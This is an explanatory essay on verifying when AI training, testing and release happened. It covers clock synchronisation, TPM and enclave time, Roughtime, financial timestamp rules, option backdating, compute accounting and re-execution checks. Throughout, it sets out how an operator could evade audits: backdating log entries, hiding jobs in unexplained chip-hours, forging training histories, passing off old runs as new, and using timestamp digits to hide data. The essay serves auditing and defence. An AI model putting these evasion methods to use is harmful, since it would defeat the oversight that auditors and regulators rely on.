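Suppose the four readings are 100.000, 190.040, 190.050 and 100.090 seconds. The offset is (90.040 + 89.960) / 2 = 90.000 seconds, so the client's clock is a minute and a half slow. The delay is 0.090 − 0.010 = 0.080 seconds. The readings don't show whether the two journeys took equally long, but at worst one of them took the whole 0.080 seconds, so the true offset lies between 89.960 and 90.040 seconds.

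Suppose the client is an evaluation server and nobody has set up NTP on it. The deployment server has the right time and releases a model at 15:00:00 UTC. The safety test ends at 15:00:40, but the evaluation server's clock is 90 seconds slow, so it records 14:59:10. An auditor who compares the two logs will conclude that the test finished 50 seconds before the release, when it finished 40 seconds after.

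If someone turns on NTP the next day, the clock will jump forward by 90 seconds, but the earlier entries will keep their wrong times. An auditor can still correct them if the time software recorded the offset it found, so an operator should keep that record with the training and evaluation logs.

### When an administrator resets the clock

An administrator can set the clock on any ordinary server, for good or bad reasons. The operating system may record the change, but the same administrator can usually edit that record.

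One defence is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on most modern server boards that holds secret keys and can sign statements with them. Under the TPM 2.0 standard, the chip keeps its own count of milliseconds, which software can move forward but not back. It also counts how often the machine has reset and how often it has restarted or resumed from sleep. On request, the chip signs all these values together with a number the requester chooses.

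The counter contains no calendar date, so an auditor has to supply one. Suppose the auditor sends a random number at noon UTC on 1 March 2027 and gets back a signed reading of 4,000,000,000 milliseconds with a reset count of 12. The auditor repeats this at noon on 30 April. Sixty days contain 5,184,000,000 milliseconds, so the second reading should be about 9,184,000,000, still with a reset count of 12. The auditor can then date any signed reading in between. For example, a log entry with a reading of 6,592,000,000 comes from about noon on 31 March.

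The chip may not run at exactly the right speed, and its owner can adjust the speed within limits, but the average rate can be calculated from the two outside readings. A jump in the counter would also show up in them. If an administrator moved the counter ten days ahead in April to make a job look later than it was, the reading on 30 April would be 864,000,000 milliseconds too high, and nobody could set the counter back.

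The defence has gaps. The counter stops when the machine has no power, although this shows up as a shortfall and a higher reset count. Like a trusted timestamp, a signed reading dates the log entry, not the work it describes. The operator can also run the forbidden job on a different machine, whose chip the auditor has never queried.

### When someone forges network time

An outsider on the network may try to feed a server the wrong time. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes NTP as lacking essential security features. With basic NTP, a client can't be sure that a reply came from the server it asked.

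Network Time Security (NTS) fixes this. The client and server first agree on keys over an encrypted connection, which the client then uses to check that each reply is genuine and unaltered. But an attacker can still delay a genuine reply. In the earlier calculation, a delay of 2 seconds would make t3 102.090, and the client would calculate an offset of 89 seconds instead of 90. The error is half the added delay, so an attacker would have to hold a single reply for two days to shift a clock by one day. The client would also measure a longer round trip, 2.080 seconds in this example, which software can reject as too long.

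NTS also has a problem at start-up. The client checks the server's certificate to make the encrypted connection, but the certificate is valid only between certain dates, so a machine without even a rough date can't check it properly.

The more serious limit for an audit is that NTS confirms which server replied but can't show that its clock is right. An operator could run its own time server with a valid certificate, set the clock back thirty days, and point every machine in the building at it, and each reply would still pass the NTS check.

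PTP is further behind. The document that would extend NTS to it was still a draft in February 2026, according to the agenda of the IETF group responsible for network time.

### Catching a time server that is wrong

Roughtime deals with dishonest or faulty servers. It gives the time only to within a few seconds, but servers sign each reply, and a client can combine replies into evidence that convinces a third party.

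The client puts a random number in its request, and the server signs a reply that depends on this number, so nobody could have made the reply before the client chose the number. The reply contains a time and a radius, the server's own estimate of its accuracy in seconds. A busy server can answer many clients with a single signature, using the same kind of hash tree that lets one root cover a million log entries.

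To check the servers against one another, the client picks at least three, run by different parties, and queries them one after another. From the second request on, it makes the number by hashing the whole previous reply with fresh random data, which proves the order of the replies. The client then queries the same servers again in the same order.

For any two replies, the earliest time that the first one allows must not be later than the latest time that the second one allows:

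time(first) − radius(first) ≤ time(second) + radius(second)

Suppose server A is 90 seconds slow and servers B and C are right. Each server gives a radius of 3 seconds, and the queries start at 15:00:00 and are sent one second apart.

| Query | Server | Time in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 14:58:30 |
| 2 | B | 15:00:01 |
| 3 | C | 15:00:02 |
| 4 | A | 14:58:33 |
| 5 | B | 15:00:04 |
| 6 | C | 15:00:05 |

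The first three replies pass the test, because a slow server followed by two correct ones looks like time moving forward quickly. The fourth fails because C's reply allows no time earlier than 14:59:59, while A's later reply allows none after 14:58:36. A client that stopped after one round would have missed this contradiction.

The client can send the six replies to whoever maintains the list of trusted servers. Ladd and Dansarie call this a malfeasance report. It proves that at least one server gave the wrong time but not which one, although suspicion here would fall on A because B and C agree. The specification leaves open who should judge such reports and remove servers from the list. It mentions an online forum of human observers as a simple option.

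A client can also use Roughtime to limit the damage from forged NTP. If it last had a reliable time *d* seconds ago, with an error of at most *σ*, and its crystal drifts by at most *φ*, then its clock can be wrong by at most

*σ* + *d* × *φ*.

If a Roughtime check has an error of up to 3 seconds and the client's clock drifts by at most 50 parts per million, then with one check a day the clock can be wrong by up to 3 + 4.3 = 7.3 seconds. The client can refuse any NTP reply that would move its clock outside this range.

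Roughtime might also help auditors in a way that Ladd and Dansarie don't propose. An operator could hash the root of its training log with random data and use the result as the number in the request. The signed reply would then show that the root existed by the stated time, much like a trusted timestamp. Using three separately controlled servers would make it harder for the operator to get a false date by colluding with one.

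The IESG, the body that approves IETF standards, has approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental specification. Ladd and Dansarie say Roughtime needs operational experience, including in maintaining the server lists. As with trusted timestamps, someone who stole a signing key could sign false times, though only for the period the key covers.

### False satellite signals

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. The receiver will then report whatever time the imitations contain.

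Galileo, the European satellite system, broadcasts authentication data that a suitable receiver can use to check that a message is genuine. As with NTS, this doesn't stop someone from recording a genuine signal and replaying it late. A data centre can also compare its receiver with network time from elsewhere, or with an atomic clock in the building. An atomic clock drifts so slowly that a sudden jump of a second in the satellite time would be easy to notice.

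Using several time sources helps only if they can't all fail for the same reason. Three NTP servers that each get their time from a GPS receiver on the same roof count as one source. Comparing sources also doesn't prevent tampering by an operator who controls the rooftop receiver, the atomic clock and the network settings. An auditor who wants an independent satellite time needs a receiver somewhere the operator doesn't control.

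### Clocks inside protected enclaves

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read or change. Intel's version is called SGX. Even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to alter a program running in an enclave, so it seems a good place to keep an AI log, though it still has to get the time from a source outside itself.

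*SoK* (2025), a survey of how far people can trust digital clocks, explains why it is hard for an enclave to get a trustworthy time. The untrusted operating system sits between the enclave and both the timers and the network card, so the enclave can't simply fetch the time from outside. ARM's TrustZone is an exception because it has direct access to a secure counter and timer. But researchers regularly find flaws in TrustZone software, and an attacker who exploits one may take over the secure clock too.

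An SGX enclave can read the processor's tick counter, but the operating system controls when the enclave runs. It can suspend the enclave for a second or a month, and the enclave cannot determine how long the suspension lasted when it resumes. The host can also alter the counter while the enclave is suspended. Intel has added a mechanism, AEX-Notify, that runs some of the enclave's own code whenever it resumes. This lets the enclave detect that it was interrupted, but it still cannot measure for how long.

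*Triad* (2023) proposed a way around this with three servers. Each has an enclave that keeps a running timestamp from its tick counter and checks for interruptions. After an interruption, the enclave discards its timestamp and requests the time from another enclave in the group, or from an outside time authority if none can respond.

Later work found two weaknesses in Triad. First, each enclave measures the speed of its tick counter through short exchanges with the time authority, and the host carries those messages. If the host delays some of them so that the enclave assumes 10% too few ticks per second, the enclave's clock runs fast and counts 60 days in 54 real ones. Second, the enclaves adopt the highest time in the group, so one fast clock moves the others forward, as *TriHaRd* (2025) points out. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*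 (2025) demonstrated both weaknesses on a working version of Triad, where an attacker who controlled one machine could make the clocks on honest machines jump far ahead.

Using the highest clock is a poor way to enforce a waiting period. If an enclave kept a model locked until 60 days had passed, the operator could unlock it early by making the enclave's clock run fast. Using the middle of three clocks instead would protect against one fast clock, but not two. *TriHaRd* proposes a replacement protocol that updates the enclaves' clocks more carefully, and in tests the protocol withstood the known attacks on Triad. An operator that owns all the machines in the group is harder to defend against because it can attack every host at once.

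A different design, T3E, takes the time from a TPM in the same machine. The host carries the messages between the two chips and could delay them, so T3E limits how many times the enclave can use each timestamp. When the enclave reaches that limit, it stops until a new timestamp arrives.

The limit is hard to choose. Suppose a program normally requests the time 1,000 times a second and the limit is 1,000 uses. The host can hold back a new timestamp for about a second before the program stalls. At night, when the program requests the time only 10 times a second, the host can hold it back for 100 seconds. A lower limit would stall the program during the day even if nobody was attacking it. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* adds that the right number depends on the code, the workload and the hardware, and that malicious users can distort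 the demand. The enclave has little to measure when a program trains a model for weeks without users.

### What financial regulators require

Stock exchanges have long had a similar problem. A share can trade on several exchanges at once, and a trader may place a false order on one to move the price on another. To prove this, a regulator has to merge separate companies' logs into one sequence. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) bases its clock rules on authorities' need to reconstruct all the events in the life of an order, across trading venues, in an accurate time sequence.

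People usually call these the MiFID II clock rules, after the directive that first contained the duty. That directive no longer contains it, and the 2017 regulation expired on 1 March 2026. The clock rules now in force are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), which received the number 2025/1155 on publication. They have applied since 2 March 2026, and they also cover firms that publish or collect trade reports. Under the version that the European Commission (2025) published in the Official Journal, the limits depend on the type of trading:

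| Whose clock | Furthest it may be from UTC | Smallest unit it must record |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that takes more than a millisecond to process an order | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Exchange that takes a millisecond or less | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Member that uses high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Trading by voice, by quotes that need a human response, or by negotiation | 1 second | 1 second |

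The 2017 regulation required fast traders to record timestamps to the microsecond, so the new requirement is ten times finer. The old table also had a 1-millisecond limit for any other trading by members, which the new table omits. Members whose trading is automated but not high-frequency must still synchronise with UTC, but they seem to have no numerical limit.

The clock rules also require firms to show where their time comes from. They may use UTC from a recognised laboratory or from a satellite system, provided they remove any known offset. Exchanges and their members must document how their system links back to UTC, review it at least once a year, and identify the exact point at which it applies a timestamp. That last requirement would be useful in AI because "release" could mean when an engineer approved it, when the first server loaded the weights, or when the first customer got an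 answer. These could be hours apart, and an operator who could choose among them afterwards could change the recorded release time without altering a clock.

The company that runs the consolidated tape, a combined feed of prices from all EU exchanges, shares part of its revenue with the exchanges that supply the data. It may suspend those payments to an exchange whose clocks don't meet the standard.

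It makes sense for an exchange to record time more finely than its clocks are accurate, because the extra digits put events on the same machine in order. But in a monitored AI data centre, an operator could use those digits to smuggle out information. If a clock may be off by 100 microseconds in either direction but records time in steps of 0.1 microseconds, the operator can choose among 2,000 values within the permitted error, which is enough to hide about 11 bits in every entry.

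The Consolidated Audit Trail is a US database of orders and trades in shares and options. Under the plan the Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2016, exchanges had to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the atomic clock at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Brokers were allowed 50 milliseconds, or one second for clocks used only for manual orders. Firms also had to log every synchronisation, its result and any time a clock drifted past the limit. An auditor with such a log could correct a 90-second offset without inferring it from shared events.

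Cankaya and colleagues cite finance as a field where regulators need complete, timestamped records even though traders try to hide things. They note that Germany's main stock exchange uses dozens of special network devices to timestamp its traffic.

Each trading firm sets its own clocks. Their timestamps can be checked largely because an order appears in at least two companies' records. If a broker backdates an order by ten minutes, its log will contradict the exchange's. A training run usually has no counterparty. When an operator trains its own model on its own chips, nobody else receives anything with a timestamp.

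### Seconds are enough if someone else can check them

Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so an error of one second is 0.00002% of that period and a 90-second offset is less than 0.002%. In the earlier example, the operator falsely claimed that training had ended on 1 February instead of 1 March. The difference is 28 days, or 2,419,200 seconds, which is 24 billion times the error that the EU allows a high-frequency trader.

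A waiting rule could therefore borrow the loosest limit in the EU table, which requires clocks to be accurate to within one second for people who trade by telephone. Ordinary servers can meet that limit with NTP at almost no cost. One-second accuracy would also settle most disputes about whether a test came before a release. In the May example, the two events were six minutes apart, and the problem arose because the clocks were four and six minutes slow.

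Greater precision wouldn't stop an operator from backdating a record by 28 days, because the operator can set back even the most precise master clock. A cheap clock accurate to the second would be far better evidence if the operator couldn't set it alone.

A timestamp rule might require times within one second of UTC, a log of each synchronisation, and a signed time from outside the company at least every hour. If someone then moved the clock by four days, it would differ from the next outside time by four days, and the operator could not explain that away as they could a gap of a few seconds.

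### Two timestamps on the same hash

Cankaya and colleagues propose a hashing device that serves as a gateway for all of a data centre's traffic. The operator and the auditor can each timestamp the same hashes on receipt, so neither has to trust the other's clock. The hashes travel through an optical fibre to a passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics that divides the light between two fibres, one leading to the auditor and the other back to the operator. An extra 20 metres of fibre on one side would delay the hashes there by only a tenth of a microsecond.

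The operator controls one component on this route, a device that evens out the timing of the hashes so that nobody can use the gaps between them to send secret messages to the auditor. The device could in principle hold hashes back, but the auditor's equipment can monitor its output, again through a splitter. The gateway also delays the traffic by an estimated 10 to 100 milliseconds, so its timestamps would be accurate to about a tenth of a second, which is more than enough for a rule that counts days.

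Suppose the auditor's list has a hash at 15:04:00 and the operator's list has the same hash at 15:02:30. If the gap has been 90 seconds for weeks, it is probably an ordinary offset, and either side can subtract it. If the gap first appeared at 02:00 on 3 May, somebody changed a clock that night or something broke. The two lists alone can't show which clock was affected, but a Roughtime reply or a trusted timestamp from the same hour could. Comparing the lists works only if the two clocks have separate time sources. If both depend on the same satellite signals, one false transmission could shift them equally without changing the gap.

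The auditor's list also makes backdating harder, because the operator can't add a hash to it for a day that has passed. If the operator signed the auditor's list at the end of each day, it couldn't dispute the times afterwards either. (The signing is an inference and not part of the published design.)

The gateway is still a concept that nobody has tested as a whole, although most of its parts are on sale. Its timestamps show only when data crossed the data centre's boundary, which may be weeks after the operator produced it. A research job that ran entirely inside the data centre might send nothing through the gateway, so the only record of its start time would be the operator's own log.

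## What happens when the company being audited writes the log?

An operator's own log can mislead an auditor even if every clock in the building is right. The company that released checkpoint c93e on 10 May, in the earlier example, could have a misleading log in four ways:

- It makes a false entry on time. At 14:58 on 10 May, the evaluation software records that c93e passed a safety test that nobody ran.
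- It backdates an entry. On 20 May, an employee adds a test result dated 8 May.
- It omits a job. A team uses c93e for research that the company had promised to delay, and nobody logs it.
- It mislabels a true entry. The log gives the right chips, hours and checkpoint for that research but calls it safety testing.

Clocks and hashes can reliably expose only backdating. If the company lodged a hash of its log with an outside service at midnight on 8 May, that hash can't cover an entry written on 20 May. But a false entry made on time still gets a valid timestamp.

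An omitted job leaves no gap in a hash chain, because the chain never contained it. The auditor would notice the omission only if the operator had logged the job, lodged the hash and then deleted the entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests that AI chips could securely count the job certificates they issue. If a chip had issued 412 certificates and the operator produced 411, the auditor would ask for the other one. But this needs chips that are much harder to tamper with than today's.

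A hash can preserve a job's label and the program that ran, so the operator can't swap either later, but it can't establish what the job was for. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This leaves less room for a flattering label, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

Vague descriptions are common even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *From Claim to Check*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, examined 61 claims that 12 model creators had made in public documents. Outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test procedures and missing access to the test setting. The other claims may well be true, but like a log entry that says only "safety evaluation", they don't give outsiders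 enough information to verify them directly.

Dean and Larsen consider three possibilities: executives may lie, a group of employees may hide work from the executives, or staff may drift towards convenient classifications without anyone lying outright. They expect formal disclosure to make boards check their figures more carefully, because directors won't want to sign something false. For false entries and labels, Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection. These need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal those people are to the company.

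### What happened when companies dated their own stock options

There are no figures on how often AI companies falsify dates, but economists have studied how often American companies falsify the dates on stock options they give their executives.

An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a share costs $20 on 3 June and $30 on 1 August. If the company grants an executive an option on 1 August but dates it 3 June, the executive can pay $20 for a share worth $30. The company could openly grant an option at $20, but it would have to record an expense, and shareholders dislike discounts. Until 2002, companies often disclosed grants months later, so they had time to look back for a date with a low price.

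*On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (Lie, 2005) covers 5,977 option grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. Of these, 1,668 were clearly unscheduled, meaning no grant had been made at about the same time the year before. In the 30 trading days before an unscheduled grant, the company's shares did about 3% worse than a standard market model predicted. They did about 2% better than predicted over the next ten trading days and almost another 2% better over the following twenty. Around scheduled grants, the shares did only about 1% worse than predicted beforehand and about 1% better afterward.

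Executives could have produced this pattern with honestly dated grants by awarding themselves options just before good news. But Lie compared each grant with five random dates at the same company and found that the part of the return driven by the whole market also tended to be low before grants and high after them. An executive may know that the company's profits will please investors next week but is unlikely to know that the whole market will rise, while anyone choosing the date afterward can see when the market was low.

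Lie could not rule out that some executives really can forecast the market. The evidence was also statistical, so it could show that backdating was probably happening but not which companies were doing it.

A law that took effect on 29 August 2002 provided a better test by requiring executives to report grants to the Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) compared unscheduled grants at large companies before and after this date. In the 1,647 earlier grants, shares did 5.6% worse than predicted over the month and a half before the grant and 3.7% better over the month and a half after. In 1,578 later grants, both figures were about 1%. Heron and Lie concluded that about 80% of the pattern had disappeared.

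They also divided 3,735 grants made under the new rule, at companies of all sizes, by how long the executive took to report them:

| Report filed after the grant | Grants | Return beyond prediction, 30 trading days before | Return beyond prediction, 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one trading day | 670 | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Two trading days | 1,857 | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| Three trading days | 546 | −1.8% | +2.6% |
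| More than three trading days | 663 | −3.1% | +7.3% |

The figures for the promptest group are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both comparisons have weaknesses, but they are more convincing together than either would be alone. The rule followed the collapse of Enron and other scandals, so executives may have become more careful for other reasons. Heron and Lie accept that this may have contributed, but it wouldn't explain why late reports look so much worse than prompt ones in the same years. In the comparison by delay, executives chose when to file, and honest ones may have filed sooner. That can't explain the drop in 2002, when the deadline changed for everyone.

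To estimate how many grants were affected, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, used a larger sample of 39,888 grants from 1996 to 2005. They reasoned that after an honestly dated grant, the share price is as likely to do worse as better than it did before. After a manipulated grant it does better. If *q* is the fraction of grants followed by a worse return, the fraction manipulated is

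*p* = 1 − 2*q*.

If 38.5% of grants had a worse return afterwards, for example, *p* would be 23%, which is their estimate for unscheduled grants at the market price before the new rule. After the rule, the estimate was 10% overall, with 7% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late. For grants reported within a day, it was 0.3%. The formula also counts other kinds of manipulation, such as granting options just before good news, but the 0.3% figure suggests that those were rare. It may miss some backdated grants, because a company that chose the lowest price of the past month wouldn't always produce the expected pattern.

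The 2002 rule shortened the time in which a company could choose a date before an outsider had a copy, though it didn't make anyone's clock more accurate. A similar rule could require an AI operator to file the hash of a finished checkpoint with an outsider within two days of the end of training. The operator could then backdate the end by at most two days, so a 60-day wait could shrink to 58 days, compared with 32 in the earlier example. Two days would still be a seventh of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Heron and Lie recommended reporting option grants on the same day or the next, and that deadline would suit short waits.

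A deadline also needs enforcement. About a fifth of the executives in the 2006 study filed late, although on-time filing had risen to 87% by 2005. Regulators could treat a late hash as a reason for closer inspection, or they could start the waiting period on the day the hash arrives, as annawang's proposal does, so that the claimed date no longer matters.

The economists could check the companies' claimed dates against daily share prices published by the stock exchanges. No similar independent record exists for training runs inside a private data centre. Filing records promptly would also do little about jobs the operator never reports.

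### Looking for missing chip-hours

In compute accounting, an auditor looks for unreported jobs by comparing the chip-hours that declared jobs account for with the total available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and the auditor checks it, perhaps by rerunning some of the jobs. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

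Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips. In 30 days they offer

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

Declared jobs explain 6.5 million, which leaves 0.7 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the missing hours could supply

700,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 10^24 operations.

This is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 operations. The auditor can rule out a secret run of 10^25 operations completed within that month, but not a run a tenth that size or smaller, or one month of a 10^25 run spread evenly over ten months.

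Compute accounting is much weaker at enforcing a ban on any early use of a model. A researcher who ran a restricted model on eight chips for a day would use 192 chip-hours, or 0.003% of the month's total. An auditor wouldn't notice so little use in a gap of nearly 10%. The method can limit how much forbidden research an operator does but can't establish when it started.

Some of the missing hours will be innocent, because some chips are always idle. The 7% idle share in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure would be 504,000 chip-hours here and explain most of the gap. But an operator could report secret work as idle time, so the auditor needs some evidence that the chips were idle, such as electricity readings.

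Chip-hours are also a poor measure of computation. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips may run at less than 1% of their peak speed or at around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Suppose each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and the operator says its jobs ran at 40% of that. The declared 6.5 million chip-hours then amount to 9.36 × 10^24 operations. If the jobs really ran at 50%, those operations took only 5.2 million chip-hours, and the operator could have used the other 1.3 million for something else.

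One way to prevent this is to assume that the operator ran its declared jobs as efficiently as anyone plausibly could:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × highest plausible utilisation)

If the highest plausible figure is 50%, the unexplained total grows from 0.7 million to 2.0 million chip-hours, even if the operator is honest. An auditor must therefore either miss some hidden work or suspect companies whose software is merely slow. Data from similar jobs on similar chips would narrow the range, but Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain.

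The auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from electrical measurements, but the estimate would include recomputation. Chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and calculate them again when needed. If the estimate is 12 × 10^24 operations and the declared jobs require only 9.36 × 10^24, the difference could be recomputation, secret training or both. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much recomputation an operator may claim. Restarts also add to the difference, because the repeated steps don't appear in the final step count.

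An operator can also declare more computing than it did. It might list one job twice under different names, or submit a program with many calculations that it never carried out. It might claim that a large model answered millions of requests when a smaller one could have predicted the answers. An auditor can search for near-duplicates and ask for a model's intermediate results as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues consider the skipped calculations the hardest of these to detect.

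All these calculations assume that the company has no more than 10,000 chips. Another 1,000 in an undeclared building would supply 720,000 chip-hours a month, more than the whole gap in the example, and the account would still balance. Lifland therefore divides verification into two jobs: checking that the computing an auditor can see was used as the company says, and checking that there isn't any more. Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, while developers may increasingly be able to spread one training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. A company can also use someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen worry about this particularly because a company can do it without explicitly lying, so they want companies to state in their reports that they don't.

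Dean and Larsen estimate that even robust auditing would leave an error of about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the operator in the example could hide 432,000 chip-hours a month, or about 6 × 10^23 operations. An operator with a million such chips could hide 6 × 10^25, six times the EU threshold. The figure makes more sense for their proposed 15% cap on capabilities research. A company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, which would weaken the cap but still slow research down. Their estimate is also for a system that companies have yet to build.

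### Running part of the job again

Compute accounting works only if the declared jobs took place as described. An auditor can test this through re-execution, running part of a declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result.

Jia and colleagues proposed a version for training in 2021, called proof-of-learning. The operator saves checkpoints throughout a run, along with the data and settings used between them. The auditor picks pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random, retrains from the earlier one in each pair and compares the result with the later one. If a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the auditor repeats 20, the check takes about 2% as much compute as the original run.

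This check works only if faking a training history is harder than training the model. Later papers showed that attackers could forge histories that passed the test. Different types of chip round numbers differently, so the auditor has to accept results that are close but not identical, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes a method that trains at a higher precision, among other steps, so that an auditor with different chips can get the same result.

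Even an exact match is only half of what the auditor needs. Baker and colleagues explain that running the declared job must give the claimed result, and that it must also be impractical to produce such a record in any other way. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on this second requirement in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They proposed several tests that a forged history would have trouble passing:

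- The starting weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random. A random order defeats attacks that rely on a carefully arranged sequence.
- Each checkpoint should show signs of having memorised the data it saw most recently. If the operator claims to have just trained on medical textbooks, the model should find those particular pages unusually easy to predict.
- The weights shouldn't jump abruptly between checkpoints.

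The last test detects when an operator has joined pieces of two different runs. If the join affects one segment out of 1,000, an auditor who repeats the training for 20 segments has a 2% chance of picking it. Measuring how far the weights moved takes much less compute than repeating the training, so the auditor can do it for all 1,000.

Baker and colleagues call these defences powerful but note that researchers have tested them only in limited experiments and that someone may find a way around them. The defences are harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody can shuffle the model's attempts before it makes them.

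An operator could also cheat by hiding the finished weights inside the "training data" and writing a training program that copies them into place. An auditor who reran the program would get exactly the recorded checkpoint, although no learning had taken place. Baker and colleagues would require operators to submit the program in separate parts: one to measure the model's error, one to work out how each weight should change and one to make the change. The auditor could run each part in isolation and check the second against a program known to be correct. Auditors could also keep the code and inspect it again years later with better tools, which might deter an operator that could fool today's tools.

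The auditor needs somewhere to do all this. Operators won't hand over their weights and data, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust, though they say this would be hard to arrange.

In a 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads can't be deployed today. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

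Lui (2026) reports in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that researchers have become more interested in checking inference first. The auditor would confirm that chips were running only permitted models, partly by repeating a sample of logged requests. If 0.1% of the logged requests had gone to a forbidden model, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Lui considers training harder to verify but warns against neglecting it, because a system that can check only inference would have to stop all training.

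Inference checks would suit a waiting period, because the auditor could leave the new model off the permitted list until the wait ended. But the checks sample only logged requests, so the auditor would still need compute accounting to look for unlogged ones.

### Why a matching result has no date

Suppose the operator declares that it trained checkpoint a41f into checkpoint c93e on 9 May. On 20 June, an auditor repeats the 600 steps and gets a checkpoint with the same hash as c93e. This is good evidence that the declared data and program lead from one checkpoint to the other, but it doesn't show when the operator ran them. The auditor's weights from June are identical to the operator's, and they would also have matched if the operator had done the work in April.

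A company that dates its own log can pass off old training runs as new. An operator that expects audits to begin in April could complete several training runs in March and keep the checkpoints. In May, it could declare one of them as new work worth 0.7 million chip-hours while using its chips for something forbidden. When the auditor repeats part of the declared run, the results match the log. The chip-hours also add up, so the operator has hidden 10^24 operations.

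Prompt filing alone wouldn't stop this, because the operator could file the hashes of the old checkpoints one at a time, as if it were producing them in May. The work has to depend on something that didn't exist in March. For ordinary training, a public random number that sets the order of the data, as in the earlier timetable, would work. Baker and colleagues mention a related option in which the auditor supplies a value that alters the computation, for instance by changing the random choices a model makes when it generates text. That might also work for reinforcement learning, by preventing the operator from passing off attempts generated in March as May's work.

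## What independent measurements could be compared with the log?

A forger who changes every copy of the time in a BWF file leaves nothing in the metadata to contradict the false date. But the audio may contain mains hum, a faint buzz that microphones pick up from nearby sockets, cables and lights. An investigator can sometimes use the hum to date the recording.

### Dating a recording by its hum

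Mains hum follows the frequency of the electricity grid, nominally 50 hertz in much of the world and 60 in the Americas. The frequency varies slightly, falling when demand is high and rising when it is low. At any moment it is practically the same at every socket on a grid, and the exact pattern of variation doesn't repeat.

The Register (2012) reported that by December 2012, audio specialists at London's Metropolitan Police had been recording this frequency around the clock for seven years. That year, three men on trial in Croydon for selling guns to gangs argued that the police had spliced together an undercover recording from clips made at different times. *How to date a recording using background electrical noise* (Heaton, 2022) describes how the police turned to their archive to show that the recording was authentic. In a spliced recording, the hum in different clips would match different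 times in the archive.

The matching has five steps:

1. Someone builds the archive in advance. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, used a computer connected to a wall socket through a small transformer.
2. An analyst filters the disputed recording to isolate the hum, often at twice the mains frequency.
3. Software cuts the hum into short overlapping pieces and estimates the frequency of each. With one estimate a second, a ten-minute recording gives 600 numbers.
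4. The software slides these numbers along the archive and calculates how badly they fit at each position.
5. The position with the best fit gives the time of the recording.

If *f* is the list of frequencies from the recording and *r* is the archive, one measure of the misfit at position *k* is

misfit(*k*) = sum over all *n* of (*f*(*n*) − *r*(*n* + *k*))².

Suppose three successive readings from the recording are 50.02, 50.01 and 49.98 hertz. The archive has 50.01, 50.01 and 49.98 at 14:03:28, for a misfit of 0.0001. An hour later it has 49.99, 50.00 and 50.02, for a misfit of 0.0026. The earlier time fits better, though three readings are far too few for a reliable match. The Metropolitan Police's audio laboratory has used an automated version of the procedure on evidence, according to *The Electric Network Frequency (ENF) as an Aid*.

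### How long a recording it takes

Hua and colleagues tested how many readings are enough by cutting random pieces out of their archive of central China's grid, adding noise, and having software look for each piece's original position. They ran 100 trials for each setting and counted a match as correct if it was within ten seconds of that position. The figures below are for noise about 300 times as powerful as the hum.

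| Length of recording | Length of archive searched | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 hour | About 50% |
| 5 minutes | Up to about 3 weeks | About 90% |
| 8 minutes | About 5½ days | 100% |
| 32 minutes | 23 days | 100% |

Matching fails for short recordings because the hum's frequency changes slowly, so one minute often looks like another. Even a ten-minute recording had about 30 near-perfect matches in a one-week archive. Taking readings more often than once a second didn't help. When the noise was 1,000 times as powerful as the hum, matching failed at every recording length.

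These tests were easier than real cases because the pieces came from the archive and had never passed through a microphone or a recorder with a bad clock. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) extracted a usable trace from only 38% of real recordings. It dated those recordings to within about a second in a 24-hour archive and perfectly separated true claimed times from false ones.

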